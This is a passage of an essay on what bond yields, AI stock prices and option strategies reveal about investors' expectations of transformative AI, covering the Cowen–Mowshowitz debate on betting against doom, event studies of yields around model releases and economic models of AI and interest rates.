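In their original post, Chow and colleagues mentioned Paul Christiano's short of 30-year government bonds. It is a purer bet on transformative AI than any of these shares, but it is expensive to maintain. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue estimated that shorting these bonds through futures had cost an average of about 2% a year since 1977, though they later found a paper that put the cost nearer 0.5%.

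Some people who expected a great deal from AI also expected AI stocks to crash. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that Nvidia had fallen by 60% in 2022, and estimated from option prices that it had about a 15% chance of halving within a year. (A reader estimated about 5% from a particular put option.) The writer thought AI companies would need revenue approaching a trillion dollars by 2030 to justify their spending on chips, and that investors might sell if revenue failed to double in a single year, even while AI's capabilities kept improving. The writer still held about half of their own stock portfolio in AI companies, and said that a 50% fall in AI stocks might lengthen their timelines by only a couple of years. Aschenbrenner's fund lost money in July 2026 because of a sell-off much like the one the post described.

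### Should people who fear AI bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen does not think owning Nvidia answers his challenge. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he wrote that people who expect catastrophe could at least short some markets or "go long volatility", which means buying contracts that gain when prices swing sharply. Several of them had told him at a conference that the end would come as a complete surprise. Cowen replied that they were then predicting that neither events along the way nor further thought about their arguments would persuade even a few more investors.

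Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, after the science writer Tom Chivers had explained why he was not short. Chivers thought that AI would most likely boost the economy enormously, making shorting a terrible idea, and that it might kill everyone, making shorting pointless. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen told people with such views to keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay off only after a very large fall. He thought most bad scenarios would include frightening events well before the end, when the owner could sell the puts at a profit. He called long positions "easy bets" because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on them.

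A blog post of 5 November 2024, *The end times portfolio is long*, uses a model to argue the opposite. As *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces it, an investor divides their savings between a safe bond, an AI stock and a non-AI stock. A higher chance of doom makes the future count for less, so the investor may spend more now, but it does not change how they should divide what they save. In the simplest version, with one risky stock, the share of savings to put in it is the Kelly criterion's answer divided by the investor's aversion to risk, and the probability of doom is not part of the formula. If the stock is expected to beat the bond by 12 percentage points a year, its variance is 0.16 and risk aversion is 2, the share is 0.12 / 0.16 / 2, or about 38%.

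This result assumes that the stock's average return and volatility stay the same every year until the end. If AI caused a visible disaster first, shares would fall while their owners were still alive, and puts could be worth buying. The model therefore shows that fear of a sudden end is no reason to go short, but Cowen's argument is about an end with warning signs, which the model leaves out.

In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #88* (2024), Yudkowsky says that investors can rarely predict prices even from a correct forecast about the world. He thinks it is fair to ask people to bet directly on what they believe, but not to taunt them for avoiding some other trade that might fail even if they are right. He asks what people think happened to markets during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Some people he knew made eight times their money on covid by betting on volatility and against cruise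 lines, but he saw nobody predict that the whole market would crash and then rebound.

Mowshowitz adds that puts against doom are a strange kind of insurance. People insure their houses because they will badly need money after a fire, but money may be useless in an AI catastrophe. He also reports a reader's memory of Cowen making the same argument in July 2008, citing 30-year mortgage rates as evidence that catastrophe was unlikely. Mowshowitz says that shorting the market then would obviously have been a mistake for someone worried about distant risks. It would have made a large profit within months because of the financial crisis, which shows that a short position can profit for reasons that have little to do with the belief behind it.

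Protection is also costly for anyone unsure of the date. Another forum post found that a fund holding futures on expected stock-market volatility had lost 90% of its value in about five years. When covid hit and volatility soared, the fund recovered only to its 2017 price. Cowen's puts have a similar problem. If someone thinks there is a 2% chance each year of an AI disaster that crashes the market, and ignores ordinary crashes, the puts must pay fifty times their cost in a disaster to break even on average.

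Cowen answered some of these objections in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), which he wrote partly in response to the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He says that investors who are unsure about timing can keep buying short-dated puts, and that if they cannot decide which stocks to short, the danger they foresee is not very systemic. He also argues that someone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has not had to lower their standard of living. His best point is that if worriers found today's evidence convincing, they should expect more alarming evidence to convince other people too, which would move prices.

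The two sides agree about most of the portfolio. Cowen tells worriers to own shares and add a few puts. Mowshowitz locked in a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021, partly because he expected AI to raise interest rates, and he accepts that distant puts would make sense in 2024 if reasonably priced. A worrier who buys no puts may therefore just think they are overpriced. Spending nothing on protection is more revealing when the person predicts years of visible AI disasters.

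Buying puts would not be good evidence of belief either. Yglesias points out that someone who thinks AI is a bubble, which for an investor is the opposite of the safety advocates' view, would buy the same puts as someone who fears an AI takeover. He knows committed safety advocates who instead recommend calls on index funds, which pay off if the whole market rises sharply.

### Why holdings are a noisy signal

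People who made money are more likely to mention it. The investor who started the 2022 forum thread had multiplied their wealth by eight, mainly with the cryptocurrency Solana, and sold near the top. Many of the people they had persuaded to buy it did not sell in time. Another forum user cited two cryptocurrencies from an effective altruist investing group that had risen 1,000-fold and 200-fold, but a commenter in the same discussion still wished someone would analyse the group's record. Habryka once ran a similar test with play money by following every stock tip that LessWrong readers had upvoted. A bet against the truck maker Nikola grew to more than 60% of the portfolio, then fell to zero when the website let his options expire. Most private losses are never mentioned. Aschenbrenner's loss was mentioned on LessWrong in *nightsky81's Shortform* (nightsky81, 2026), but only after CNBC had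 reported the forced sale.

Some people own AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs. A writer at the personal-finance blog Monevator wrote, "Better I own the robots than someone else". This reasoning requires only some chance that AI will replace the investor's work, so a person with long timelines could do the same. Similarly, donors to AI safety who own AI stocks will have more to give in the futures where AI advances fastest and the need is greatest.

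The same belief can also lead people to bet against AI stocks. One forum commenter suggested that those who are very pessimistic about controlling AI should bet on a crash. The commenter reasoned that a crash would slow AI down and that a slowdown offers the best chance of survival, so money for safety work would do the most good then.

Others refuse to invest because they fear it would speed up AI or cloud their judgement. When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, but the purchase can raise the share price, which helps a company that pays its staff partly in stock. Mowshowitz considers this effect negligible for Microsoft and Google, which already have all the money they can use, and is much warier of buying private stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Habryka worries more about judgement, and has urged friends at AI companies to get rid of their shares. He has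 considered setting up a fund to buy shares from safety researchers, so that blowing the whistle would not ruin their finances.

Avoiding AI stocks could be very expensive if AGI arrives. The writer who warned of a crash estimated that if AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would beat the index roughly tenfold. In a November 2026 entry in *Ariels Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, Ariel_ (2024) nonetheless argued that people who work on AI safety should keep AI to at most 10% to 20% of their wealth, so that they would not be tempted to oppose a pause in its development. Another user, jacquesthibs, replied that they had made that decision in 2022, after reading the discussions about Nvidia and TSMC. They had previously worked for Canada's energy regulator, which bars its staff from investing directly in oil and gas. They wrote that the decision "likely cost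 me a lot of money" and that their portfolio would make it look as if they had never expected much from AI.

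## What the AI stock boom says about market beliefs

Aschenbrenner and the investors on LessWrong control a tiny share of the world's money. Almost everyone with a pension or an index fund has a stake in the AI stock boom, so the boom might be better evidence of what the market as a whole expects.

In 2023, people who doubted short timelines could cite share prices as well as interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6% that May and added that asset prices "look pretty normal". According to the essay, if investors expected AGI, prices would vary more than they used to, and a gap would open between companies AGI would help and companies it would replace.

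### The boom and the selloffs

The values of AI and technology companies have recently risen unusually fast. Anthropic's value rose from about $60 billion to about $1.5 trillion in under two years. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres. It also cites a Goldman Sachs model in which companies invest about $765 billion in AI in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) notes that the gap has widened since 2023.

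The boom reversed sharply twice in 2026, in July and in October. Aschenbrenner's fund lost two thirds of its value in July. Chip stocks fell that month while the software companies he had expected AI to hurt rose, so the gap between AI's likely winners and losers narrowed within weeks. But investors were worried that spending on data centres would not pay off, and whether it does depends more on profits over the next few years than on when AGI arrives.

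### Why high share prices need not mean belief in transformative AI

A simple formula for the value of a share is:

price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors require, g is the yearly dividend growth they expect, and the formula assumes both last forever. If r is 8% and g is 5%, a share is worth 1/0.03, or about 33 times its dividend. If g rises to 6%, the share is worth 50 times its dividend. One extra percentage point of growth raises the price by half, yet 6% is far below the 30% growth that transformative AI might bring.

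A small drop in expected growth can also cause a large fall in share prices. If expected growth falls from 6% to 5.5%, the multiple drops from 50 to 40, and the shares lose a fifth of their value.

Faster expected growth might not raise share prices, because under the interest-rate rule r rises along with g. If both rise by one point, r − g is still 3% and the multiple is still 33. If people dislike uneven consumption strongly enough that r rises by two points when g rises by one, the multiple falls to 25. AI companies could still do well, because their dividends might grow much faster than the economy. But investors can expect a few companies to take a larger share of profits without expecting explosive growth.

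Expectations of extinction also can't be inferred from share prices, which is another reason to prefer interest rates. If investors came to believe that there was a 1% chance each year that everyone would die, they would want about one more percentage point of return, so r would rise from 8% to 9% and the multiple would fall from 33 to 25. Dividend growth of 4% instead of 5% would have the same effect, and optimism about AI profits could completely offset the fall.

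In a note published with their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "simply futile" to look for AI timelines in share prices. Readers suggested comparing AI stocks with other stocks, but they also pointed out that nobody knows what Nvidia, then worth about $400 billion, would have been worth without any prospect of AGI.

Anthropic's valuation has the same problem. At $1.5 trillion, the company is worth 7.5 to 12.5 times the yearly revenue that, by Aschenbrenner's estimate, professional investors expect it to reach by the end of 2027. Investors might pay as high a multiple for any company growing that quickly if they thought its profits would last.

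Some buyers may have no view about profits either, because in a bubble people pay a high price expecting to sell at a higher one. Wang and Chen conclude that parts of the AI industry were in a bubble in May 2026, but not all of it. The largest chip suppliers had real revenue and high margins to support their share prices. Private model developers, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits depended more on gains that had not yet arrived.

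Companies' own spending may be better evidence, because they are committing money based on a forecast. Andrews and Farboodi mention a 2026 paper in which Wachter and Wachter infer from this spending that investors expect high economic growth but are very uncertain about it. But in the Goldman Sachs figures, spending rises from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion in five years, or about 16% a year. A successful new industry could grow that fast in an otherwise ordinary economy.

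### Real yields since 2022

The US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It averaged 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and reached 2.73% in May. The 10-year real yield was 2.95% on 3 December 2026, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). That is higher than the 30-year yield was in May, so the 30-year yield has probably risen further.

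In the 2023 model of Chow and colleagues, a rise in the yield of this size corresponds to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the yield in May was also almost exactly what the model gives with no AI. The rise is evidence about AI only if nothing else has moved interest rates.

Inflation and the Federal Reserve's expected response to it could also explain much of the rise in real yields in 2026. Consumer prices rose by 4.1% in the year to October, and at the start of December market prices fully reflected a quarter-point rate rise from the Fed, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Real yields go up when the Fed fights inflation by raising rates by more than expected inflation rises. This fits the finding in *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) that most of the increase in 10-year yields since February was in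 real yields rather than expected inflation. The economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the 10-year yield, and all three attribute much of its rise to expectations of higher short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026).

Borrowing to build data centres may also have contributed, as Halperin suggested in March, but investors could expect a construction boom to continue for years without expecting transformative AI.

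### Bond yields around new AI models

Too many things affect the level of yields for anyone to isolate the part due to AI. Andrews and Farboodi instead measured how yields changed when news about AI arrived. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, beginning with ChatGPT. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

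On average, long-term bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Inflation-linked yields fell too. The interest-rate rule predicts that yields would instead rise if a new model made people expect explosive growth or extinction. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, possibly because some outsiders had tried the models early.

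A new model can disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. One question there is when a general AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person) and tests of robotic skill. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 and did not change by a statistically significant amount around the other 13.

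With only 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025, chance could easily produce a pattern, so the paper used three tests to check for this. The first replaced the real dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates produced a change as large. The second kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days. The third ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast had moved and checked whether yields had moved in the same order. The table shows how likely such strong results would be if AI releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many maturities at once.

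| Test by Andrews and Farboodi | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Random dates, releases that moved forecasts earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Shifted yields, releases that moved forecasts earlier | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Rank correlation with forecasts | 0.3% | 44.1% |

The evidence is fairly strong over the shorter period and much weaker over the longer one. Dropping any one, two or three releases doesn't change the direction of the result, though dropping certain pairs or trios makes the result statistically insignificant. Controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news doesn't change the direction either.

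Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They define transformative AI more loosely than Chow and colleagues do, as AI with "a large and sustained impact on living standards", which could mean growth well below 30%. Their result is good evidence against the commenter's guess that bond traders had never considered AI, but weaker evidence that traders expect explosive growth.

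The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In the paper's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected economic growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so the yearly chance must have been at least 2.9% in November 2022, or about one in four over a decade. Few bond investors can have believed that before ChatGPT came out. The paper calls the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

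Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 showed no clear change around the same dates. If the releases were important news about AI, one might expect Nvidia's share price to react before government bonds did, although the effects of higher expected profits and a higher required return could cancel each other out.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives another reason for caution. He added many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to an earlier version of the sample. That made 47 models, of which 23 were open and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones. Over all 47 releases, the average change was close to zero. (The rise around open models was less certain than the fall around closed ones.)

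Open and closed models use much the same technology, so a general belief that AI will speed up growth does not explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit. A closed model might enrich a few technology companies, while an open one might lead many firms to borrow to build their own systems. The release dates might also have coincided with other news. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

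### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Taken literally, the simplest model implies that investors who see AGI getting closer expect slower growth, or think that extinction and abundance have become less likely. If so, the interest-rate rule still works, but investors draw strange conclusions from AI progress. Several economists have proposed explanations in which investors expect faster growth and yields fall anyway.

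**Workers may expect to lose.** Caleb Maresca's 2026 model (abstract quoted on Marginal Revolution) drops the assumption that everyone shares in growth. When AGI arrives in the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets and earn less from work, so they expect to consume less even while the economy booms.

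The rule r = ρ + σg is consistent with this if g is the growth in those savers' own consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a saver who expects their consumption to fall 1% a year will accept a real rate of 1% − 1% = 0%, however fast the economy is growing. Maresca's model is therefore a serious problem for the argument that low rates rule out expectations of explosive growth. Low rates could mean that investors expect AI to have little economic effect, or that they expect large gains that will go to other people.

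A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, AI replaces all human workers, and the richer a household is when this happens, the more of the AI labour it controls. Households compete to own capital because it brings a claim on future AI labour as well as its normal return. Bonds bring no such claim, so they have to pay more interest to attract buyers. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Both models assume that AI takes over most human work, so that assumption alone does not determine whether rates rise or fall.

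**The gains may go to people who save them.** Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth than poor ones do. If AI mostly enriches the rich, total saving increases, and some of it goes into safe bonds, lowering their yields even if nobody becomes poorer. Chow and colleagues assume that people who expect to be richer will save less today, but that effect could be too small to notice if most of the gains go to people who would save them anyway.

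**US debt may become safer.** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the government's budget. If productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for ten years, official estimates say that tax revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would work in reverse. Most of the extra revenue would be available to repay lenders, so they would accept a lower yield. The article estimates that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. (A note at the end gives 1.01 points for the same scenario.)

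Around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. If 0.1 points of extra growth a year lowers yields by 0.7 points, investors needed to expect only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year to explain this fall. That change is far more believable than those in the simplest model, but far too small to be a sign of transformative AI.

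Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this explanation. If investors thought US debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. Kung and his co-authors add that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s. The effect of safer debt on yields is also limited, because lenders already treat US debt as very safe and only a modest amount of risk is left to remove. It might offset the effect of slightly faster growth, but it could hardly offset that of 30% growth.

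All three explanations concern growth, and none gives people who expect to die soon a reason to buy 30-year bonds. They therefore cast much more doubt on the claim that markets do not expect explosive growth than on the claim that markets do not expect extinction.

### AI stocks as insurance

In Chen's model, fear of AI could raise the price of AI stocks. The reasoning is similar to that of the individual investors who buy AI shares in case they lose their jobs. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface and had AI agents generate the rest.

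In the model, each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. If it happens, the economy immediately grows by half, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so that investor can consume only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%. The investor would like to own the private stakes that gain most, such as those of founders, but cannot buy them. Listed AI shares are the best substitute, because they pay more when the investor is poorer and needs the money more.

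With a 0.1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI stocks trade at 10.4 times their dividends and other stocks at 9.8 times. With a 1% chance, those multiples rise to 26.5 and 13.3. A 1% yearly chance is about 10% over a decade, so the price of AI stocks can more than double even if investors think AGI will probably not arrive within ten years. The risk of extinction reduces the effect, because AI stocks can't insure investors against a singularity that kills them. If a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the multiples at a 1% yearly chance fall to 20.5 for AI stocks and 12.0 for other stocks.

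The same fear should make safe bonds more attractive. If the model also included a safe one-year bond, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity without extinction would lower the bond's yield by about 2.4 percentage points. The direction of this effect matters more than its size, because the model's interest rates are unrealistically high. Chow and colleagues predict the opposite direction. If the typical investor is afraid of losing from AI, we should expect both expensive AI stocks and low real rates, a combination that seems inconsistent if everyone expects to gain from AI.
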